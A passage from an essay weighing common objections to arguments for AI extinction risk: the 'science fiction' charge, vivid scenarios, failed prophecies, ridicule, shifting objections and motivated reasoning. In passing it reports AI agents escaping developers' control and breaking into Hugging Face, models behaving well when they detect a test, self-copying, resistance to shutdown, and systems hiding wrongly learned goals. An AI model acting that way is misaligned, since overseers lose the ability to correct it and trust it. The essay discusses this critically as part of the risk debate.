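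Without such evidence, critics can make the charge about almost anything a company does. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Anthropic's statement of June 2026 that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and treats it as an attempt to manufacture public trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that promises of a transformed life sound like hype, while warnings prompt people to ask why the company is racing to build the technology. Even OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra could be read as advertising the model's power.

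*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) tests the sincerity of industry leaders by arguing that those who believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. Continuing to build is good evidence that a leader doesn't believe this. It is weaker evidence of insincerity in a leader who fears systems still some years away, or who thinks less careful rivals would carry on. The wish to sell AI also can't explain every warning, since many of the academics who warn have no AI product to sell.

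In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". That may be fair, but it doesn't answer the question about motives.

### Scarce attention or a change of subject

The case for step 6 doesn't require longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Some critics nonetheless attribute concern about extinction to longtermism. A longtermist might put a small cut in the risk of extinction ahead of building a hospital.

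Where the next $10 million should go depends on how much good it would do, which that figure alone doesn't settle. Suppose spending it on safety research would reduce the 0.1% risk by one part in a million. That would save eight lives in expectation, so if checking hospital software with the same money would save 50, the hospitals should get it. If the research would instead reduce the risk by one part in 100,000, it would save 80 lives in expectation and should get the money. Nobody can measure the effect of safety research that precisely, so people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about priorities.

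The objection is a real claim about scarce attention when the speaker names the resource, who controls it and what it would otherwise be used for. "This committee has four hearings left, and it should spend them on police use of facial recognition" is a claim the committee's members can weigh. But someone who is asked whether a system might resist shutdown and replies "What about biased algorithms?" is changing the subject. Someone who responds to news of a wrongful arrest by saying that extinction would be worse is also changing the subject.

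## What does calling the argument science fiction do?

Someone who replies "that's science fiction" hasn't said which of the six steps is false. Stories about something are very weak evidence for or against its being possible. People wrote about trips to the Moon for centuries before anyone went there, and they have also written a great deal about time travel, which nobody has managed.

The speaker may still have an argument in mind. They may mean that the scenario comes from stories instead of evidence, that vivid detail makes it seem more likely than it is, or that it resembles many failed prophecies. A joke about films also needn't end the discussion. LeCun and Zador's "Don't Fear the Terminator" has a film robot in its title but goes on to give a reason to doubt step 4.

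### Did the idea come from films?

People reason from fictional evidence when they treat events in a story as if somebody had observed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, warned against this in 2007. Authors choose events that make a good story, so we can't learn from fiction how often such events happen.

The warning against reasoning from fiction applies equally to people who expect humans to beat the robots with courage and a clever trick, as they do in films. MIRI, a research institute that works on the alignment problem, points out in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that fictional wars between humans and machines usually give both sides a chance because this makes better drama.

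In Field's survey, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". The respondent is right that films are a bad guide, but the six steps don't depend on that plot.

This objection succeeds only if a critic can show that at least one step is supported only by stories. That was easier to argue before real systems had escaped their developers' control. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) acknowledges that a scenario once associated mainly with the Terminator films now draws on several real hacking incidents. It blames the developers for encouraging the behaviour and then no longer paying attention. Investigators can check that claim, but such inattention is also very close to what step 5 predicts.

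Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. This may well explain why the public listens to warnings about AI, but concluding from it that the warnings are false would be the genetic fallacy.

### Does vivid detail make it seem likelier?

A kitchen fire that starts when a tea towel falls on the gas ring while the owner answers the door is less probable than a kitchen fire. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone:

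P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A detailed story therefore can't be more probable than any one of its parts, though it can easily feel more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together, so the two averages can't both be right.

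People can make the same mistake with some AI scenarios. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. If this requires four events, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 0.8%, however easy it is to picture.

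Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, objects to this scenario in detail. He compares making such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where the order, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right or "the whole thing collapses". This is a good reason to doubt that a system could kill everyone with such a virus, but it doesn't address other methods.

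Critics complain of sparse details when people who warn of AI risk give no scenario, but every detail added to a scenario makes it less probable. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, admitted that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". Speakers can reasonably offer a scenario as one example of how a catastrophe might happen, as long as they estimate the overall risk separately.

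Sceptics tell stories with several parts too. For example, "The developers will notice, agree to stop and find every copy" combines three claims, so it can't be more probable than the least likely of them.

A researcher could test whether vivid detail has inflated people's fears by asking one group for the chance of Larsen's plague and another for the chance of any AI catastrophe. If the first group gave the higher figure, the story would be misleading them. Field's small reading experiment showed no sign of this among machine learning researchers, since the vivid scenario he gave some respondents had no clear effect on their views.

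### Is it another failed prophecy?

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known comparison with religion in a 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He called belief in a coming superintelligence "Religion 2.0", with an all-powerful being, a promise of immortality, a feeling of urgency and a need for money. MIRI restates the underlying argument more soberly, saying that people have often believed the world was about to change completely, that they have nearly always been wrong, and that some have ruined their lives preparing for it.

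The argument works if AI risk belongs in the same class as those prophecies and has no better evidence. MIRI replies that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost money. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to examine their arguments and results to tell them apart. MIRI also imagines the plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives, which a critic could have dismissed because almost nobody who says such things is right.

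A poor record among similar claims can set a sensible starting point, though MIRI is right that it can't settle the matter. To use invented numbers, if one in 1,000 predictions of this kind comes true, the odds start at 1:999. If the evidence for AI risk is 20 times as likely when the prediction is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. Most people would still call the prediction unlikely, although a 2% chance of extinction would deserve a lot of work.

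The record is also biased. Every prophecy of human extinction that people have been able to check was false, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. People can check forecasts of smaller disasters whether they turn out right or wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale didn't happen, partly because of the crops that Norman Borlaug bred.

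Some critics who compare the warnings to religion are asking for a way to test them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They found that all three required human action and faced serious obstacles, but could not rule extinction out.

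Researchers can't test extinction in advance, but they can test parts of the argument, such as whether a system resists correction or behaves differently when it detects a test. Cegłowski said in 2016 that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Experiments on shutdown have since made that out of date, though they reveal little about systems far more capable than today's.

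His talk also contains objections that don't depend on the comparison with religion. He described a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games, as evidence that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, which is a reason to doubt step 4. This gave the two sides facts and incentives to argue about, and MIRI answered that companies have little reason to build an unambitious machine.

### Finding the claim inside the insult

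In an interview, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015) linked to the interview in February 2015. People repeat a short version of the comparison, and Ng wrote one himself in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

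The full version, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, contains a better argument. Ng said that Mars might have a serious overpopulation problem in hundreds of years, but that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said dangerous AI might likewise be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work on it usefully. These are claims about timing and what early work can achieve, so they are objections to step 6. The following year, he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

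Ng's timing looks less plausible now, since even the cautious experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving by 2050. His comparison also assumes that the danger will grow slowly and visibly, as a population does. In Stuart Russell's alternative comparison, people are already moving the human race to Mars without having considered what it will breathe.

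The word "cult" is harder to read as a claim about the argument. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* reports that Andreessen, a technology investor, accused people who warn about AI of "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". Even if that were true, the group could be right about every step of their argument. The accusation could still affect how much weight their agreement deserves, because if members adopt their beliefs under social pressure, the number of people who agree is weaker evidence that they are right.

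The labels "doomer" and "cult" don't identify a flaw in an argument. People concerned about AI risk also have labels for their critics. Field mentions "accelerationist" as an insult, and he took his classification of objections from Roman Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Denialism*. Calling a critic a "denialist" doesn't explain what is wrong with their objection either.

The respondent who told Field that the assigned text contained only "dramatic narrativization" was making a fair request for evidence, which should be answered by supplying some. Another respondent dismissed the text's forecast of huge improvements within a few years with a swear word, and compared it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's reasoning. According to this respondent, Kurzweil had assumed that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Despite the swearing, this is a sound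 objection to one way of predicting when step 1 will happen.

### Turing's ostriches

Turing (1950) listed objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the consequences "would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He thought people rarely put it so openly but that it affects most of us. He thought it was probably strongest in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

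Turing thought this objection called for consolation rather than refutation. He thought most critics who argued from mathematical results about the limits of machines would accept his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as a basis for discussion. He guessed that people who held this objection "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

Turing's question about criteria is also useful for asking people who call AI risk science fiction what result would make it science. But Turing was writing about whether machines can think, not whether they are dangerous, and he offered no evidence about anyone's motives. People who believe in the risk can also misuse his diagnosis by assuming that every critic is avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, which lets them avoid setting criteria of their own.

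### The price of asking

Ridicule can discourage people from asking questions without giving them a reason to change their minds. When a doctoral student asks whether AI could escape control, they risk looking foolish to the people who will write their references. If enough students keep quiet, each may think they are the only one with the question.

One doctoral student in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues said anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The same ideas circulated "quite liberally in Silicon Valley". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. One participant also mentioned fear of losing university funding. Researchers at the leading AI companies, by contrast, said their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject.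 The interviews record what people expected to happen, not how often colleagues mocked anyone.

Experiments on other topics suggest that ridicule affects what people say more than what they believe. Leslie Janes and James Olson reported in 2000 that students who had watched someone ridicule another person conformed more to other people's opinions. In a 2018 study by Anthony Lantian and colleagues, people who imagined defending a conspiracy theory in public expected others to judge them harshly and exclude them.

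The label "conspiracy theory" seems to have much less effect on belief. Michael Wood tested it in two experiments in 2016, with 150 and 802 participants. In the larger one, participants read an invented news story about political corruption that called the accusations either a conspiracy theory or corruption allegations. The label did not significantly reduce belief in either experiment. Later work by Karen Douglas and colleagues suggests that people apply the label to claims they already disbelieve.

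None of these experiments concerned AI. Wood's participants also read alone, so we can infer little from his results about a laboratory meeting. In a similar experiment, machine learning researchers could comment on an argument about AI risk, either privately or in front of colleagues, after some of them had heard a senior researcher call it science fiction.

### Asteroids and the Jupiter effect

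Astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and early 1990s complained of a "giggle factor". Stronger evidence then made the danger harder to ridicule. Geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico dating from the extinction of the dinosaurs, and in July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998, the year the asteroid film *Armageddon* came out, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

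Another prediction from the same period deserved the scorn it got. *The Jupiter Effect*, a 1974 book by John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, argued that an alignment of the planets in 1982 would disturb the Sun and so alter the Earth's rotation, setting off a great earthquake in California. Astronomers pointed out that the planets would be spread over about a quarter of a circle and that their pull on the Sun was tiny, and the earthquake didn't come.

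Both ideas sounded like disaster films, so a listener who judged them on that basis would have laughed at both. People could distinguish them by looking at craters, orbits and the size of the forces involved. These two cases are also easy to choose in hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate what share of ridiculed warnings turn out to be right.

AI risk falls somewhere between them. Researchers have real examples of systems pursuing the wrong goals and escaping control, which is more than Gribbin and Plagemann had. But they have no equivalent of an impact crater, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe on that scale. They can't estimate how often such catastrophes happen the way astronomers can for impacts.

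### Where the label survives

Bengio wrote in 2024 that extreme risks from AI were "not being systematically ridiculed anymore". A year earlier, many leading AI scientists had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% for extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Prospect reported. That month, according to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, but not usually ones they consider fictional.

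The label is still in use. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk to a new audience. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", although he accepts that AI poses many real risks.

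These critics were mostly attacking the claim that AI will kill everyone soon. Loss of control itself has become much harder to call fiction since agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A few quotations can't show how common the label still is among machine learning researchers, and Bengio's remark was only his impression. Someone could measure the change by counting how often researchers use such terms in papers, talks and posts from 2022 onwards.

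Marcus also showed that a person can reject the scenario without ridiculing the person describing it. When Coxon's opponents spread false claims about his career, Marcus corrected them by pointing out that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that Coxon could therefore presumably describe what people there were thinking, even if some of his predictions lay outside his expertise.

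## What does it show when the objections change and the conclusion does not?

Suppose a researcher dismisses AI risk because she thinks AGI is decades away. A colleague shows her forecasts that give it a fair chance of arriving much sooner. She accepts them, but says people could just turn a dangerous system off. The colleague describes a system that copies itself to other computers, and she replies that developers would catch the problem in testing. He then tells her about models that behave well when they detect a test. She has now given up three objections and is as sure as before that there is nothing to worry about.

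All three objections were substantive. But if losing them made no difference to her confidence, her confidence probably didn't rest on them.

### The reason that was decisive

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who said they rejected his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He doubts that this was their real reason, since nobody raised it when he wrote about human rationality. He expects that if he got a PhD, the same people would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university.

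A person's true reason, as he uses the term, is whatever was "decisive as a matter of historical fact" when they first rejected the idea. It might have been a quick impression that the idea resembled science fiction or a cult. If asked why they rejected it, they look for a justification and may find one that had nothing to do with the rejection. "True" describes only the cause, so the stated reason could still be the better argument.

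Yudkowsky gives the example of Eric Drexler, who proposed a form of nanotechnology. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and got the PhD, but Yudkowsky never heard that those critics had changed their minds. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky did not survey the critics, and some may have read the details and found them unconvincing.

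Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign in its favour. The conclusion depends on who hired the arguer, so no argument added afterwards can make it better evidence about the diamond. Someone who instead lists all the signs first and then estimates an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

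If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, a blue stamp on box B is still evidence of a diamond, whoever points it out, though a listener should also look for signs the arguer left out. Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution about one's own thinking. He warns against using it to dismiss opponents, since even the world's cleverest arguer may say something true, such as that the Sun is shining.

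*Against the Bottom Line* objects that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for reasons, and then check them. On this view, bias does harm during the checking, when people stop too early or look for better arguments only for the side they prefer. If so, the researcher did nothing wrong by starting with a conclusion, and she should be judged by how she responded when her reasons failed.

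### The three-failure calculation

Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe would require three independent failures, each with a 20% chance.

| What the person believes | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures are necessary, each with a 20% chance | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |
| One of them has a 50% chance after all | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 2% |
| One of them is certain | 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
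| Two of them are certain | 1 × 1 × 0.2 | 20% |
| One is certain, but a fourth failure with a 20% chance is also necessary | 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |

If a colleague proves that one of the failures is certain to happen, this person can reasonably still call catastrophe unlikely, but their estimate has to rise from 0.8% to 4%. That fivefold increase matters a lot to anyone deciding how much work the risk deserves.

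The last row shows how an honest person can end up back where they started. One of their objections is answered, they think of another, and the two changes to their estimate cancel out. But if they had thought of the fourth failure at the start, their first estimate would have been 0.16%. An honest person can once find an overlooked reason that exactly offsets the objection they lost. If this happens every time an objection is answered, the person has probably settled on the conclusion and is choosing reasons to fit it.

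People rarely give figures in conversation, and "unlikely" could describe every row of the table. If someone uses the word both before and after an argument, a listener can't tell whether their confidence has changed. It helps to ask beforehand how much an answer would matter. The organisers of the eight-week debate in 2023 did this when they asked sceptics how much their estimates would rise if there were evidence of an AI system evading shutdown.

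### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists also protect their theories by changing other assumptions. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, says that a research programme has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of extra assumptions that its supporters are willing to revise. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a physicist who believes in Newton's law of gravitation keeps the law and checks whether the atmosphere has distorted the observations, or proposes that an unknown planet is pulling on the known one.

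Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses two cases from astronomy to show that defending a theory by adding an assumption can lead to a discovery or a mistake. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating the effect of an unseen planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

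Lakatos's test is whether a repaired theory leads to surprising predictions that come true. He thought Marxism failed it, because its defenders explained each failed prediction with assumptions "cooked up after the event". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction counts only if rival theories and conventional wisdom don't make it too. By this standard, the researcher who retreats to "developers would catch it in testing" has made a useful repair if she then predicts what the tests will catch that her opponents expect them to miss.

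Lakatos thought people could honestly hold on to a struggling theory as long as they kept its failures on the public record, since such a theory can recover. He also thought that some physicists, asked what result would make them abandon Newton's theory, would have been as unable to answer as a Marxist. So a researcher who can't immediately name a result that would change her mind is not necessarily dogmatic.

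Gershman shows how much confidence should change. Let h be the central belief and a an extra assumption that led to a failed prediction. If the result rules out h and a being true together, but otherwise favours neither, then

P(h after the result) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] ÷ [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)],

where P(a|h) is how likely the person thought the assumption was, given the central belief.

Suppose a researcher was 90% sure that language models will never lead to AGI. She thought that if she was right, there was a 50% chance they would also never reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An OpenAI model reached that standard in 2025. Assuming a model was certain to reach it if she was wrong about AGI, her confidence that she is right should fall from 90% to about 82%. Her confidence should fall to 89% if she had given the Olympiad prediction only a 10% chance, and to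 47% if she had given it a 90% chance.

So a person can stay confident after a failed prediction without motivated reasoning, especially if the prediction was never important to them. But in Gershman's model each failure lowers confidence a little, and the small drops add up. If five independent predictions fail, each of which she had thought 30% likely, her confidence should fall from 90% to about 60%. If it is still 90%, she hasn't taken the failures into account.

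The formula describes how people should revise their beliefs, but psychologists and philosophers dispute how closely people follow such rules. Mandelbaum argues that people change their beliefs to maintain a "psychological immune system" rather than to follow the rules of probability.

### Innocent explanations

The first person to comment on Yudkowsky's essay about true rejections pointed out that someone can have more than one. A researcher with several independent reasons may mention whichever comes to mind, concede it, and remain nearly as confident because of the others. Her replies would look like a series of retreats even if she had held all those reasons from the start.

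The first reply may also be improvised. Gates asked people unfamiliar questions on a video call, and someone with thirty seconds to answer may well say something they don't much believe. Giving up a reply like that should barely affect their confidence in their conclusion.

People also have good reason to distrust arguments they can't rebut on the spot. Someone who can't find the division by zero in a proof that 1 = 2 should still not believe the conclusion. With arguments about the future, though, even a distrustful listener should change her mind slightly. Suppose she gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. She expects to hear an argument she can't answer 90% of the time if the claim is true and, because clever people can argue for almost anything, 60% of the time if it is false. Hearing one should raise her estimate to about 1.5%. She should be just as wary of clever arguments that AI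 is safe.

A small update is easy to mistake for none. The sceptics in the 2023 debate raised their estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change that would be hard to notice in conversation. People may also change their minds after the conversation ends.

Yudkowsky lists several respectable causes of long disagreements, including specialist knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, and a profession's habits of thought, which may have good reasons behind them. He also lists self-deception and the fear of having been wrong. He suggests humbly asking whether the stated reason is the real one, or whether the objection comes from an intuition or professional outlook. He advises leaving the more embarrassing possibilities for the other person to consider privately, because in his experience conversations deteriorate quickly when people psychoanalyse each other in public.

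### Julie and Mark

Psychologists use the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding on to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) introduced the term in *Moral dumbfounding*, a study in which they told people a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together while travelling in France. They use two forms of birth control, and no harm comes of it. Most people who hear the story say at once that this was wrong.

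The experimenter argued against whatever reasons the participants gave. If they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, the experimenter pointed out that the story included birth control. Many eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." In another task, they were asked to sign a paper selling their soul to the experimenter for two dollars, with a note at the bottom saying it was not a binding contract.

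These participants look a lot like the researcher with three failed objections. But *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) challenged the usual interpretation, arguing that people often don't believe the story's assurance that the act was harmless. If so, participants who seemed to have no reason did have one, which the experimenter had told them to ignore. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, adds that the effect was poorly understood and that the only direct evidence for it came from the 2000 study.

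The same misunderstanding can easily arise over AI. The neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed could not believe that anyone would build a CEO AI to maximise profit. Someone with that doubt can lose every argument about how the CEO AI would behave and still reasonably doubt that the danger is real, because they never accepted that anyone would build it. One should therefore ask whether a person finds the scenario believable before concluding that they have run out of reasons.

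### Changed answers in the interviews

In Gates's interviews, 21 people gave more than one answer about when AGI would arrive. Of the nine who said both that it would come and that it never would, four put it more than 200 years away, three between 50 and 200 years, and two within 50 years.

A person who moves from "never" to "in more than 200 years" has changed their claim but has hardly any more reason to start work now, while one who moves to "within 50 years" has changed their mind about something important or was speaking loosely the first time. The stated conclusion changed in either case, so these nine are not clear examples of people who swap objections and keep the same conclusion. The labels recorded what people said, not how sure they were. To find that pattern, a researcher would have to ask for a probability at the start of the conversation and again after discussing each objection.

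Field and colleagues interviewed a former researcher at a leading AI company who recalled the objections people had raised there over the years. "They just turned out to be false," he said, explaining why people inside the companies take rapid progress seriously. Having watched several confident predictions fail is a fair reason to doubt the next one, but he did not say which objections he meant or how many had held up. Participants at the companies also said that firm believers often choose to work there, which could affect what they remember.

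His remark also doesn't show that any one person moved from one objection to another. If one critic said in 2020 that language models would never do arithmetic, and another said in 2024 that they would never plan, each made a single claim, but someone who has heard both can easily feel that "the sceptics" keep changing their story.

### What machines will never do

Turing made this complaint in 1950, when he described critics who granted that machines could do many things but insisted that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Their suggestions for X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He offered an innocent explanation, that people had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that.

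Replacing one test of general intelligence with another can be the right response. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it could do little else. The sensible conclusion was that chess needs less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought. By 2023 language models had shaken him much more, and he said publicly that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

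LeCun's case is harder to judge. Some of his 2024 examples of what language models do badly are out of date, but he still rejects the models as a route to human-level intelligence. He has other reasons that could support the same conclusion. Without probabilities from before and after the examples became outdated, nobody can tell whether losing them made him less sure.

People can guard against changing their objections to keep the same conclusion by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds. In 22 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. A researcher at a large technology company said he might agree that an intelligence explosion was closer if models got better at judging research ideas, including in areas whose papers they had not trained on. A professor gave the example of a model that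 could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.

Such tests can turn out to be bad. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a limit on AI development is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to capture. A researcher at a leading company thought AI might pass a threshold set today and it would be "just like not that big of a deal". Both researchers were discussing limits that would trigger a response from governments or developers, but personal tests have the same problem. A sceptic may be right to dismiss a milestone once AI has passed it, but should then explain why it was a bad test and whether their confidence has changed.

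### How the case for the risk has changed

People who warn of the risk have changed their arguments too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* (2014) to machines that pursue a goal their designers chose badly. In the standard example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Developers then built language models, which learn from text and rewards and usually understand what a person means by a request. Writers on AI risk now worry more about a system that picks up the wrong goals in training and hides them, a danger that Hubinger and colleagues analysed in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

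People who warn about AI risk made some of these arguments before they needed to explain why chatbots seem harmless. Bostrom had already described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* argued that a machine could understand human values without sharing them. By Lakatos's standard, having made these arguments in advance counts in their favour.

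When people change their objections but keep their conclusion, that doesn't settle whether they should have become less worried. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the discussion forum LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes much as people do. He concluded that developers had something close to a usable description of human values, which MIRI's writers had expected to be very hard to produce. Since this part of the problem had become easier, he thought the estimate of the whole danger should fall. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care about those values. He can reject Barnett's conclusion only if the easier part never contributed much to his estimate of the danger.

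The arithmetic is the same as for the sceptic. Suppose someone in 2014 saw two independent routes to catastrophe, a badly written goal and a wrongly learned goal, each with a 20% chance. The total risk was 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If language models show that the first route is closed, the total falls to 20%. To keep the estimate at 36%, the person needs a new route or a reason to think the remaining one is more dangerous than it seemed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 might be such a reason, but the person should state it and say how much it adds to the risk.

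Few people have published figures that would show whether they did this. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate in 2022 without revising the probabilities of his six premises, so readers can't see which part of the argument had become stronger. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates and explained why. Lifland has revised his dates for superhuman AI researchers, but those dates don't show whether his probability of catastrophe changed.

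Some people have reversed their conclusion. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed it would be moral, but he gave up that view a few years later. Bengio once thought it was too early to worry. Both now warn of the risk, and anyone who has moved the other way is now counted as a sceptic. Each side can therefore look as though nobody in it ever changes their mind, because the people who did are now on the other side.

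## Is there evidence that professional identity drives some replies?

A researcher who still dismisses AI risk after three of her arguments against it have failed may have another reason for her view. People who worry about the risk often suggest that the reason is professional identity. On this hypothesis, some researchers reject the argument for AI risk because accepting it would threaten the worth of their work or their place in the field.

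If professional identity drives some replies, the same researchers would have rejected the argument less often or less firmly had they seen the same evidence with nothing at stake. Showing that they have something at stake doesn't establish this, since people with a lot to lose can also have good reasons. It would be surprising if no machine learning researcher had ever been influenced this way, but it is much harder to say how many are and how much it changes their views.

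### How a wish can affect reasoning

Psychologists call reasoning "motivated" when the wish to reach a particular conclusion steers it. Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memories mainly for facts that support that conclusion, without noticing that they are leaving others out, and so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

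A skilled researcher who wanted the risk argument to be wrong would probably still give a sensible reply. She might remember the failed predictions of rapid progress, forget the ones that came true, and find a real weakness in the argument.

In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only if it described the risks as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no such difference. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, people rated the research methods as less sound if the evidence threatened their habits. These people still recognised which parts of the research were stronger, so their wishes affected their judgement but didn't override it.

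Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance helps explain where such wishes come from. People are uncomfortable holding beliefs that clash, and may change one to relieve the discomfort. "I do good work" clashes with "my work might help to kill everyone." However, Kunda reports later experiments in which a clash alone was not enough to change people's attitudes. People changed their attitudes when they had freely done something with foreseeable bad consequences, which made them feel like fools, but not if they could reassure themselves in some unrelated way that they weren't.

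Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied identity-protective cognition, in which people defend the beliefs of a group they belong to. Someone who disagrees with their colleagues may lose friends and standing, while being wrong about a distant danger may not harm them for years.

Intelligence offers little protection against motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan explains that wishes can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. In *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection*, Kahan (2013) found that political conservatives were not especially prone to motivated reasoning, and that people who did best on a test of reflective thinking showed it most. He also warns that we may notice motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us,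 which would itself be motivated reasoning.

If researchers mainly protect the worth of their own work, those who build the most capable systems should be the most likely to reject the risk argument. If they mainly protect their group's beliefs instead, they should accept or reject the argument as their colleagues do.

### Bengio and Hinton on their own past

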